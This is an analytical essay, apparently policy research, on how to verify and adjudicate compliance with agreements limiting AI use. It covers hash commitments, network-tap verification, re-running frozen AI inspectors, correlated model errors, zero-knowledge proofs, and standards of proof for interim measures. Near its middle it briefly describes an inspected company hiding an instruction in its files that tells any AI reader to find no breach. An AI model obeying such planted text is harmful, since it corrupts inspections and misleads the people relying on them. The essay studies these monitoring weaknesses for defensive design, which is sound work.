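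Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports an objection from trial lawyers that "machine-generated" could include location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit routinely. In May 2026 the committee held the rule back and narrowed the wording to artificial intelligence. The new draft would require reasonable notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

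Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years off. The committee heard from expert panels on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI output from that of ordinary software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

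Two companies can adopt the draft's four tests without waiting for the judges, but they would have trouble relying on an expert. An expert can explain how a language model works in general, but usually can't explain why it flagged one purchase and passed the next. The expert can report how often the model was right on cases with known answers, so the companies would probably use the draft's exception for other proof normally.

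### What B hands over before anyone accuses it

The commitments that B gives A before any inspection also prepare B for an appeal. B would usually make them with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a string of, for example, 256 bits. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. B gives A the strings and keeps the files. If B later produces a purchase record, anyone allowed to read it can hash it and compare the result with the string that A has held since the spring.

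A bare hash can leak a short record. If A suspects that B bought 5,000 chips from a certain supplier, it can write out that purchase at every plausible price, hash each version and look for a match. B prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it opens the record. B can also send one string instead of 2,000 by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single string remains. To show later that one record belonged to the set, B supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and eleven are enough because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

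A commitment can't show whether a record was true. If the head of a team wrote minutes for a meeting that never took place and committed to them that evening, the minutes would still match the commitment. A commitment also doesn't reveal records that B left out. B should number its purchases in sequence so that gaps are visible, and the inspector should compare the total with payments in the bank records. If B can't produce a record that it committed to, the deciding body can draw an adverse inference.

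### A verifier that holds only signed hashes

Cankaya's 2026 draft deals with omissions by not letting the inspected party choose what to hash. Devices called network taps sit on the cables of the inspected data centre, hash all the traffic that passes and sign the hashes. The verifier, which in a treaty would be the other government, receives only those signed hashes. The inspected party, which Cankaya calls the prover, keeps the traffic in plain text, along with a manifest of what it claims each stretch of traffic contained. The prover also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they release only the signed hashes.

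When the verifier picks some of the hashes to check, the computers in the guarded room check them against the corresponding plain text. They then repeat the AI computation that the manifest describes and screen it for breaches. A powerful but untrusted machine can do the heavy calculation, because nobody tells it which answer the prover claimed, so it can't fake a match. This avoids the need for a single computing centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

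The check can fail in three ways. If the prover can't produce text that fits the hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the prover may have described its work falsely, or there may have been a technical fault. If the parties' computers disagree with one another, an investigation begins. A dishonest verifier could also make its own computer fail whenever a secret has a certain property, learning one bit each time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults.

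Some parts of the design do not exist yet, and it suits data centres better than purchasing departments. A tap on B's purchasing system would record the AI's recommendation and the manager's click, and would keep B from omitting either. It would miss any corridor conversation that might prove B innocent. B would have to commit to minutes and calendars itself, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Because the plain text stays in storage, the verifier can examine old records again with better software. Cankaya counts this as a strength, because a cheater can't know what future software will detect. For B, it could mean that no finding of compliance is ever final. The parties could let A reopen a period within, say, two years, after which B may delete the text.

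### Repeating the same inspection

B needs to know that the inspector examined on appeal is the same one that judged it. Before the inspection, the operator should commit to the model's parameters, instructions and settings, and deposit a copy with the deciding body. That rules out a commercial model that runs only on its maker's servers, because the maker can update or retire it before the appeal. A model whose parameters anyone can download would work, and so would a private one if its maker agreed to the deposit.

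Repeating a run exactly takes more than the same model and files. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a language model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off. Servers process several users' questions together, and the size of the group changes the rounding in the calculation. After He and colleagues removed that effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. Cankaya therefore wants the log to include the group size at each step, along with the type of chip, the software versions and how the work was divided among chips.

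If an exact re-run gives a different finding, somebody has changed something or the equipment was faulty, and the original finding should be set aside. If it gives the same finding, the inspector was accurate in Judge Smith's narrow sense, but B learns nothing about the inspector's judgement, because an exact re-run repeats any mistake the inspector made. For example, an inspector that mistook an automatic "received" message for an AI's approval would do so in a thousand re-runs, and the agreement might impress arbitrators who did not understand the reason for it.

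The appeal body learns more by repeating the run with small changes that should not matter, such as a different order of records or a reworded question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 disputes from real cases and asked who should win. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes named a different party. Newer models may be more consistent, though Rowstron's prototype also gave inconsistent answers to loose questions. If B's inspector flags a purchase in eleven runs out of twenty, the deciding body should know that the case was close, which a single run would not show. In Houston, scores of −2.01 and −1.99 put teachers in different categories, although the union's expert saw no meaningful difference between the two scores.

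The agreement has to fix the number of runs in advance. A purchase that the inspector flags nine times out of ten still has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten runs, so B could clear itself of most findings by asking for repeated runs. A could overturn a finding of compliance in the same way.

Furman's report observes that a party cannot cross-examine an AI process, but a frozen inspector allows something close to it. B's expert could change only the approval time of a flagged purchase, from ten seconds to ten minutes, and run the inspector again. If the flag disappears, the inspector relied on speed, and B can challenge that reasoning. A long series of such experiments would reveal the whole test, so only experts in the restricted circle should see the results.

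### A second opinion from another model

Another way to catch a misjudgement is to have a different model check the flagged records. This helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all 2,000 of B's decisions were innocent, and each model wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent decisions. The inspector would then report 20 breaches on average. If the checking model's errors are independent of the inspector's, it will confirm an average of 0.2 of those 20. If it repeats half of the inspector's errors, it will confirm ten.

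The 40 flags in B's case would then be about 20 real breaches and 20 false alarms. The checking model might also miss some real breaches, so the table assumes it recognises 18 of the 20.

| How many of the inspector's false alarms the checking model repeats | Real breaches confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent errors) | 18 | 0.2 | 1 per cent |
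| A quarter | 18 | 5 | 22 per cent |
| Half | 18 | 10 | 36 per cent |
| All | 18 | 20 | 53 per cent |

Recent studies give little reason to expect different models to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and the most accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

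Neither result gives the number needed for the table. The 60 per cent counts only questions that both models got wrong, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. The appeal body needs to know how often the checking model repeats a false alarm on purchase records. It can measure this only by giving both models decisions known to be innocent. The parties could prepare these control cases in advance, for example from purchases that a neutral observer witnessed.

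The measurement takes many control cases. Cankaya gives the formula for random checks. If a flaw affects a fraction *p* of cases, a sample of *n* contains at least one flawed case with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 300, this is about 95 per cent, so an inspector that flags none of 300 innocent controls probably has a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Measuring the overlap takes far more controls, because only those that produce false alarms give information about it. If 2,000 controls produced 20 false alarms and the checking model repeated ten of them, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. In the table, a check is useful at the low end of that range and poor at the high end.

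Changing the model cannot remove every error. If managers discussed a purchase in a meeting without minutes, every model that reads the file will lack that fact, and all of them may reasonably flag the purchase. B can correct this error only by adding evidence. The checking model is useful when the evidence is in the file and the inspector misread it, so the appeal body should run it after B has replied, with B's minutes and calendars included. B might also have hidden an instruction in its files telling any AI reader to find no breach. A different model may be less easily fooled, but a trick that works on one model often works on others.

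### Reading a sample

People on the appeal body can read some of the flagged decisions themselves. Suppose 4 of the 40 flags are false and the readers choose ten at random. The chance that they miss all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30,

or 30 per cent. With a sample of 20 it falls to about 5 per cent. If half of the flags were false, a sample of ten would almost certainly contain some of them, since all ten would be genuine only about once in 4,600 attempts. So a small sample can expose an inspector that is wrong half the time, but B can't rely on it to find a few mistakes.

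With only 40 flags, the appeal body should read them all, because the sample saves too little work to be worth the risk. Sampling becomes necessary when an inspector flags thousands of items. The parties could then agree that if readers find more than a set number of errors in the sample, either the whole finding is thrown out or the readers must read every flag. Without such a rule, A could claim that a finding with two errors in a sample of ten was still mostly right, even though nobody knew which of the unread flags were wrong.

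Sampling would be more useful to A if the inspector had cleared B. A has the commitments but can't see the records, so it could pick 300 record numbers at random and have the appeal body read those records. If B had broken the rule in 1 per cent of its purchasing decisions, the chance of finding at least one breach would be about 95 per cent. The appeal body would see 300 records, and A would see only the result.

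### Proof without showing the records

All these checks require A to trust a person or machine that reads the records. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting one party convince another, through a calculation, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) discusses such proofs as an option for people who would otherwise have to expose a secret or fail to prove their point.

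The proof involves a public calculation *C*, a public input *x*, a public result *y* and a secret *w*. It shows that the prover knows a *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*. Here *x* could be the commitments that A already holds, and *w* the records behind them. B could prove that all 2,000 records contain a named manager's signature, or that 25 of the 40 flagged purchases have a calendar entry that predates the approval and lists at least three invitees. A would check the proof on its own computers without learning who was invited or what B bought.

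The operator of the inspector could use the same method. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an authority commit to its decision rule in advance and then prove, for each decision, that it applied that rule. B would know that nobody had tightened the time limit just for its case, but it still would not know the limit itself, so the proof could not replace a gist.

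Proving that a whole language model ran correctly is possible but slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) by a model with 13 billion parameters. If each purchase record were that long, proving one pass for each of the 40 flagged purchases would take about nine hours, and doing so for all 2,000 would take nearly 19 days. More chips would shorten this, but the strongest models are much larger. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof may not reproduce a borderline answer. These systems can hide the model's parameters but normally have to publish its structure. Cankaya treats them as a later replacement for the guarded room, if they become efficient enough.

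Someone also has to translate the legal question into a statement to prove, and B would choose a convenient one if allowed to. For example, B could easily prove that a calendar entry has three invitations, but it could also easily fake the entry. Likewise, a proof about a program covers only what the program does. Such a proof could have shown that New York's DNA software ran exactly as written, including the part that left out data.

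## How sure the deciding body must be, and what may happen before the appeal ends

Re-tests and samples reduce the deciding body's doubt about the 40 purchases but rarely remove it. The body must still decide how sure it must be to rule against B (the standard of proof) and which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question (the burden of proof). It also needs a rule for the months before an appeal ends, because restricting B during that time could penalize an innocent company, and waiting could let a guilty one keep breaking the agreement.

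### More likely than not, or good reason to believe

British civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether something is more likely true than false. In 2008 Lord Hoffmann called this "a binary system in which the only values are zero and one", because once a judge thinks an event probably happened, the court treats it as certain. The rule works badly for a finding with many parts. If the deciding body thought each of the 40 purchases was 55 per cent likely to be a breach, it would record 40 breaches but expect only 22 to be real. Any penalty that grows with the number of breaches should therefore be based on the expected number.

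The OPCW team that identifies users of chemical weapons in Syria applies the standard of "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. Lawyers generally regard this as lower than the balance of probabilities, though nobody has given it a percentage. In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team identified. Despite the lower standard, the investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They also examined whether somebody had staged the attack, for example by placing a cylinder from an earlier strike at the scene, and had experts simulate over 40,000 trajectories.

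The standard did limit what the team could find. In its first report, in 2020, the team blamed the air force for the attacks on Ltamenah but could not establish with enough certainty who had given the orders. One government rejected the report, arguing that the words "reasonable grounds" showed that the team had failed to reach an unequivocal conclusion.

A low standard is easier to defend if somebody else makes the final decision. The OPCW (2020) explained that its investigation team only establishes facts and leaves questions of compliance to governments. But the treaty sets no higher standard for the governments' vote. When Syria lost its voting rights in 2021, nobody had been required to decide whether the accusation was more likely true than not. If an AI inspector needs only reasonable grounds to report a violation, the agreement should require the deciding body to apply a stricter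 test before it rules that a violation occurred.

### Who has to prove what

The WTO's Appellate Body set out its rule on the burden of proof in 1997, in a dispute over American limits on imports of Indian wool shirts and blouses. Whoever asserts a fact must prove it, whether complaining or defending. Once a party has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption, the other side loses unless it rebuts the presumption. How much evidence is enough varies from case to case.

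*Barcelo on Burdens* (2008) criticises this rule as ambiguous. A panel might accept a weak initial case and then, in effect, make the defendant disprove the whole accusation. This mistake could occur during the panel's deliberations and not appear in its report. Panels may also require less of the complainant when the defendant ignores their questions, as Turkey did in a dispute over rice imports.

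The shifting burden suits an AI agreement in one respect, because B holds the records. A would present the finding and the inspector's results on cases with known answers, and B would then have to explain the 40 purchases. B can reasonably be expected to search its own minutes and calendars, but not to answer the inspector's reasoning without having seen it. The burden should therefore shift only on points where B has received both the list and a gist of the reasons. If B claims an exception, such as an emergency clause that allowed an AI to buy spare parts, B should prove that the exception applied.

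### The minister's assessment

British courts ask for much less proof when a minister acts on a risk to national security. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in the case of Shamima Begum, who lost her British citizenship after leaving London for Syria as a schoolgirl, that an appeal tribunal should not substitute its own assessment of the risk for the Home Secretary's. The UK Supreme Court's *U3 (AP) (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)* (2025) explains how far that principle goes.

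U3 lived with her husband and three children in territory held by the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship, judging that she had aligned herself with the group. U3 appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears such cases partly in secret. The commission accepted that her evidence strongly supported her claim that she had become disillusioned and would have left if she could, but some of the closed evidence cast doubt on this claim. U3 argued that the commission should have decided for itself, on the balance of probabilities, whether she had aligned herself with the Islamic State.

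The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Reed reasoned that a risk is only a possibility, so evidence too weak to prove a fact can still establish a risk. He borrowed an earlier judge's example of officials in 1940 who had received five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft. They could not have found that any particular sighting was of an enemy bomber, but they would have been right to sound the air-raid warning. Even if the commission had thought it less than 50 per cent likely that U3 had ever been in Syria, the Home Secretary's decision could have been rational. It would not have been rational if there had been no real possibility that she had been there.

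Lord Reed also held that the commission should give the minister's view "very considerable weight". Intelligence officers know better than judges whether an informant has been reliable, and a minister answers to Parliament for mistakes. The UK Supreme Court found this deference consistent with European human rights law, which requires an independent tribunal that can reject a security claim with no reasonable basis in fact, as the commission has done.

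The air-raid comparison makes the decision look easier than it was. A false warning means a night in a shelter, whereas U3 lost her nationality and could not return to her children, who had gone back to Britain in 2019. Lord Reed's test takes the gravity of the consequences into account, but the commission asks only whether the minister weighed them rationally.

Neither reason for deference applies to the dispute between the two developers. A is not accountable to anyone on B's side, and it gains if B loses. The deciding body can test the AI inspector on known cases, so it need not trust the operator's expertise. The body should also separate past facts from future risk, which British security law treats together. Whether an AI made 40 purchases last spring is a question of past fact. In *Rehman*, a 2001 deportation case, Lord Slynn wanted the government to prove specific past acts on the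 balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court later preferred Lord Hoffmann's view that it need not, but Lord Slynn's rule would suit a verdict against B better. What B might do during an appeal is a question of risk, and the reasoning about unconfirmed sightings is sound for that question.

### Should secrecy raise the standard?

If B received a gist that let it answer most of the case but not all of it, the deciding body could demand more than a bare probability. A judge who has heard only the accuser on some point, and feels 60 per cent sure, might have felt much less sure after hearing the accused. A higher standard allows for the answer B could not give. It also encourages disclosure, because if A needs 51 per cent with full disclosure and 90 per cent without it, A has a reason to disclose whatever it safely can.

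A higher standard of proof still depends on how sure the judge feels, and in secret cases judges can feel sure and be wrong. In the BBC case, the BBC's recording stopped an MI5 officer's false evidence. A standard of 90 per cent might not have, because courts normally trust such a source. The risk of misplaced certainty is also a reason to be wary of letting a strong closed case replace a gist, which AF (No 3) forbids. If the body already gives untested evidence less weight, as the European court in Kadi II allowed, raising the standard as well discounts the same evidence twice.

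Another possibility is to keep the standard of proof for the full penalty and impose a lighter one when the evidence falls short. For centuries, courts in continental Europe required a confession or two eyewitnesses for the full punishment of a serious crime, but often imposed a lesser one on strong suspicion. This reduced the damage done by a mistake, but it punished people whose guilt nobody had proved, and a judge who could hand down a light sentence had less reason to acquit. A rich company may also find it worthwhile to break the rule and pay a light fine.

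Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for a different reason. A party might commit many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. If ten incidents are each 30 per cent likely to be real breaches, and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, so ignoring all ten would be a mistake. If the doubts share a cause, however, such as an inspector that misreads one type of file, the chance could be as low as 30 per cent. The deciding body would need to know whether the doubts were independent before combining the incidents.

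As a workable compromise, the body could impose a lasting penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from the agreement, only if the case B had a chance to answer proved the breach on the balance of probabilities. Evidence B could not answer could support only temporary measures that the body can undo. Some guilty companies would face only a few months of restrictions, but A could avoid that by disclosing more.

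### The threshold for acting early

Temporary measures need a threshold of their own. Let *p* be the probability that B is in breach, given everything the deciding body knows. Let *W* be the harm of restricting B until the appeal ends if it has complied, and *D* the harm of leaving a breach running for the same period. If the body acts, it does harm *W* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it waits, the expected harm is *pD*. Acting is better when

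*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

With *W* = 1 and *D* = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, and with the values reversed it is 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, so the balance of probabilities is the right rule. The old criminal-law maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives 10/11, or about 0.91. A false air-raid warning does little harm compared with an unannounced raid, so the threshold for giving a warning is close to zero.

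In this formula, *p* is the body's degree of belief after seeing the evidence, not the inspector's accuracy. If the inspector's error rate is one in fifty, its mistakes alone could account for the total of 40, so that total should barely raise *p* above what the body believed beforehand.

The formula also compares only two choices, but the body usually has more. Suppose the body could either suspend B's large purchases, which stops any breach, or place a neutral observer in B's purchasing department to confirm that a human makes each large decision. The table uses invented numbers, with *W* = 1 and *D* = 4 as before.

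| Measure during the appeal | Harm if B is innocent | Harm if B is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Neutral observer | 0.1 | 1 |
| Suspension of large purchases | 1 | 0 |

Using an observer is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.1/3.1, or about 3 per cent. Suspending B's purchases is better than using an observer only when *p* exceeds 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. A body that compared suspension only with doing nothing would suspend at 20 per cent, even though using an observer would lead to less than half the expected harm. An agreement should therefore prepare mild measures, since having one available greatly raises the level of proof needed to justify a harsh one.

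### Can the parties agree on the two harms?

Once a dispute has begun, the companies can't be relied on to choose fair values, because A will exaggerate *D* and B will exaggerate *W*. Before any dispute, each company knows that it could end up on either side, so each has a reason to choose fair values. That reason is weaker if one company expects to be accused more often, perhaps because it relies more heavily on AI for purchasing.

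Part of *W* is measurable. Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, rents for $2 an hour. At that price, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 30 days wastes $144 million of computing. The full loss is larger because the owner also loses time against competitors. *D* is harder to estimate because it depends on what an undetected breach would lead to. Part of the harm may also fall on people outside the agreement, whose losses neither company has much reason to count.

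Even a single legislature can change how it weighs the two harms. British control orders required reasonable grounds for suspecting a person of involvement in terrorism. The measures that replaced them in 2011 required the Home Secretary to reasonably believe that the person was involved. Parliament raised the standard to the balance of probabilities in 2015 and lowered it to reasonable belief again in 2021. The parties to an AI agreement might do better to list what the deciding body may do at each level of suspicion, without using numbers. The list would imply a ratio of *D* to *W* that the parties wouldn't have to name, and they could revise the list every few years.

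Superpowers could disagree too much for any list to work. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from superintelligence is unacceptable. Someone who puts *D* at 99 times *W* would set the threshold at 1 per cent, but a government that doubts the danger would not accept a shutdown on so little evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement begins with ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans, and treats military force as a last resort that requires credible evidence.

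The formula gives little help with that last step. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so *W* might be nearly as large as *D*, which would put the threshold close to one half. But both values are guesses, and a government that thought *D* ten times as large as *W* would be ready to attack at 9 per cent. A bombing also cannot be undone if an appeal later clears the accused. Force might be the only way to stop a programme that is about to succeed, but the deciding body should then rely on evidence it has checked at the site or in the accused state's own records, rather than on one rival's intelligence.

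### Measures that stop short of a penalty

Baker and colleagues list several responses to an ambiguous finding, in rising order of severity. The inspecting side first asks for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. It can then focus on the suspicious site or team by interviewing more people or checking a larger random sample, much as the IAEA takes a new inventory of a nuclear plant when the figures are inconsistent. The burden of these extra checks also gives the inspected side a reason to keep careful records.

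After that, the tests could release more than a yes or a no, and people could read material that only software had processed. The inspected party's own employees would read it first, but eventually the other side might read the inspected party's code. In an extreme case, the inspecting side could demand that the accused party switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. Baker and colleagues call this an emergency measure because of its economic cost.

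A less severe measure can be harder to reverse. If the accused wins its appeal, it can restart its computers, but it can't take back code that a rival has seen. An innocent developer might prefer a ten-day pause to an inspection of its training methods, while one with a product launch next week might prefer the inspection. If either measure would settle the doubt, the agreement could let the accused choose.

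Baker and colleagues also warn about equipment that can both detect a breach and punish it, such as chips that stop working when they lose their authorisation. Whoever controls the equipment could quickly cripple a rival, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. In an agreement between two states, the accused would then have a veto, as in the draft on superintelligence. A neutral third party could hold the deciding approval for short pauses, even if the two states kept control over any harsher measures.

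### Deadlines and compensation

Temporary measures can last a long time. In the U3 case, the Home Secretary made the order on 22 April 2017, four days after giving notice. Under British law, the appeal is supposed to provide the fair hearing afterwards. U3 appealed in May 2018, the commission ruled in March 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. U3 lost, but an appellant with a good case might also have waited years. The investment group LetterOne had sold its broadband company before a judge ruled on the government's order, so winning the case would not by itself have returned the company to it.

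The WTO makes the opposite choice. Its panels cannot order a government to suspend a disputed measure while the case continues, and a government that loses normally owes nothing for the harm done before the ruling. Thailand's duty on Polish steel had been in place for almost four years when the Appellate Body ruled. A government can therefore protect an industry for years with a disputed measure, even if it expects to lose the case. Neither model suits the dispute between A and B, where a few months could decide who wins a market.

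A short measure that expires unless renewed would be safer. The body might place an observer in B's purchasing department for 30 days and extend the period only if A showed that the suspicion was still justified after B's reply. Days lost because B missed deadlines would not count towards the 30, so B could not delay until the measure expired.

An innocent B should also receive compensation, and courts have sometimes been slow or sparing with it. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed the 2009 British order against Bank Mellat, partly because the Treasury had not let the bank respond before acting. The bank then claimed billions of dollars, and the Treasury settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum. An Iranian company, Safa Nicu Sepahan, had its European assets frozen in 2011 on an allegation the authorities could not substantiate. It claimed several million euros and received €50,000.

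Private litigation is a better model. In England, a company that asks for an injunction before trial must normally promise to pay the other side's losses if the court later decides it should not have granted the injunction. A could make the same promise and deposit money with the deciding body in case A later refused to pay.

No court can make rival states pay each other compensation. Under an agreement that caps computing, compensation could be a higher computing limit instead, though no proposal discussed here includes this. A country that had switched off its chips for 30 days and was then cleared could have the lost chip-hours added to its limit. It would not get back any lead it had lost in the meantime.

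### Accusing and appealing in bad faith

A promise to compensate also discourages false accusations. If A must pay *W* whenever it is wrong, and avoids *D* whenever it is right, A gains from asking for a suspension only if *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). A would then apply the same threshold as the deciding body, using what it privately knows about its informant. So A should be liable for the harm a mistaken suspension causes, even if the mistake was honest. Inspections harm B much less, so A should still compensate B for those only if it abuses them.

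Having to pay for B's losses won't deter A if A gains more than B loses. Suppose a suspension stops B from fulfilling a contract that would have earned it $3 million, and A takes over the contract and earns $10 million. After compensating B, A is still $7 million ahead. The body could order A to hand over its gain, but it would need A's accounts to calculate the gain, and those are secret too.

A party might also make an accusation to learn a rival's secrets. B can often clear itself only by producing minutes, which A's outside experts in the restricted circle could then read. The WTO's requirement of a first showing could help prevent this. The deciding body alone would read B's minutes until it was satisfied that the finding called for an answer. If the minutes explained the purchases, the case would end without A's experts seeing them.

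B could appeal just to gain time. If nothing changes until the appeal ends, B benefits from every month of delay, however weak its case. A fine that grows with each further breach would reduce that benefit, and an observer would remove most of it. The body could also refuse a full hearing if B's appeal disputed no specific purchase and identified no fault in the test, provided B had first received the gist of the evidence.

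A can benefit from delay too. Once B's purchases have stopped, A has no reason to hurry and could keep asking for more time to consult its informant. The 30-day limit works against this, and so does the deposit, because A's potential bill grows with each day of the suspension. If the deciding body causes the delay, the observer should replace the suspension until the body is ready to rule.
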